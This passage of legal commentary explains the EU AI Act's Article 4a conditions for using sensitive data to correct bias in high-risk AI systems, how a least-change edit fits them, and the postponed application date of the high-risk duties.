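For high-risk systems, the processing must be strictly necessary. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same result. It must also limit reuse of the data, protect it with up-to-date security and delete it once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper notes that a provider has to meet all of these safeguards. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits in January 2026.

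A formula such as the least-change edit suits these conditions fairly well, because it uses group labels only to calculate averages. But deleting the labels afterwards makes it harder to check whether the gap returns when the model or the applicants change, because the provider would have to justify collecting them again.

Article 4a covers only the processing of data. Anti-discrimination law governs whether an edited model's decisions are lawful. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review. Until then, providers of such systems may use sensitive data to correct bias under Article 4a, but the Act's high-risk rules do not require them to look for it.
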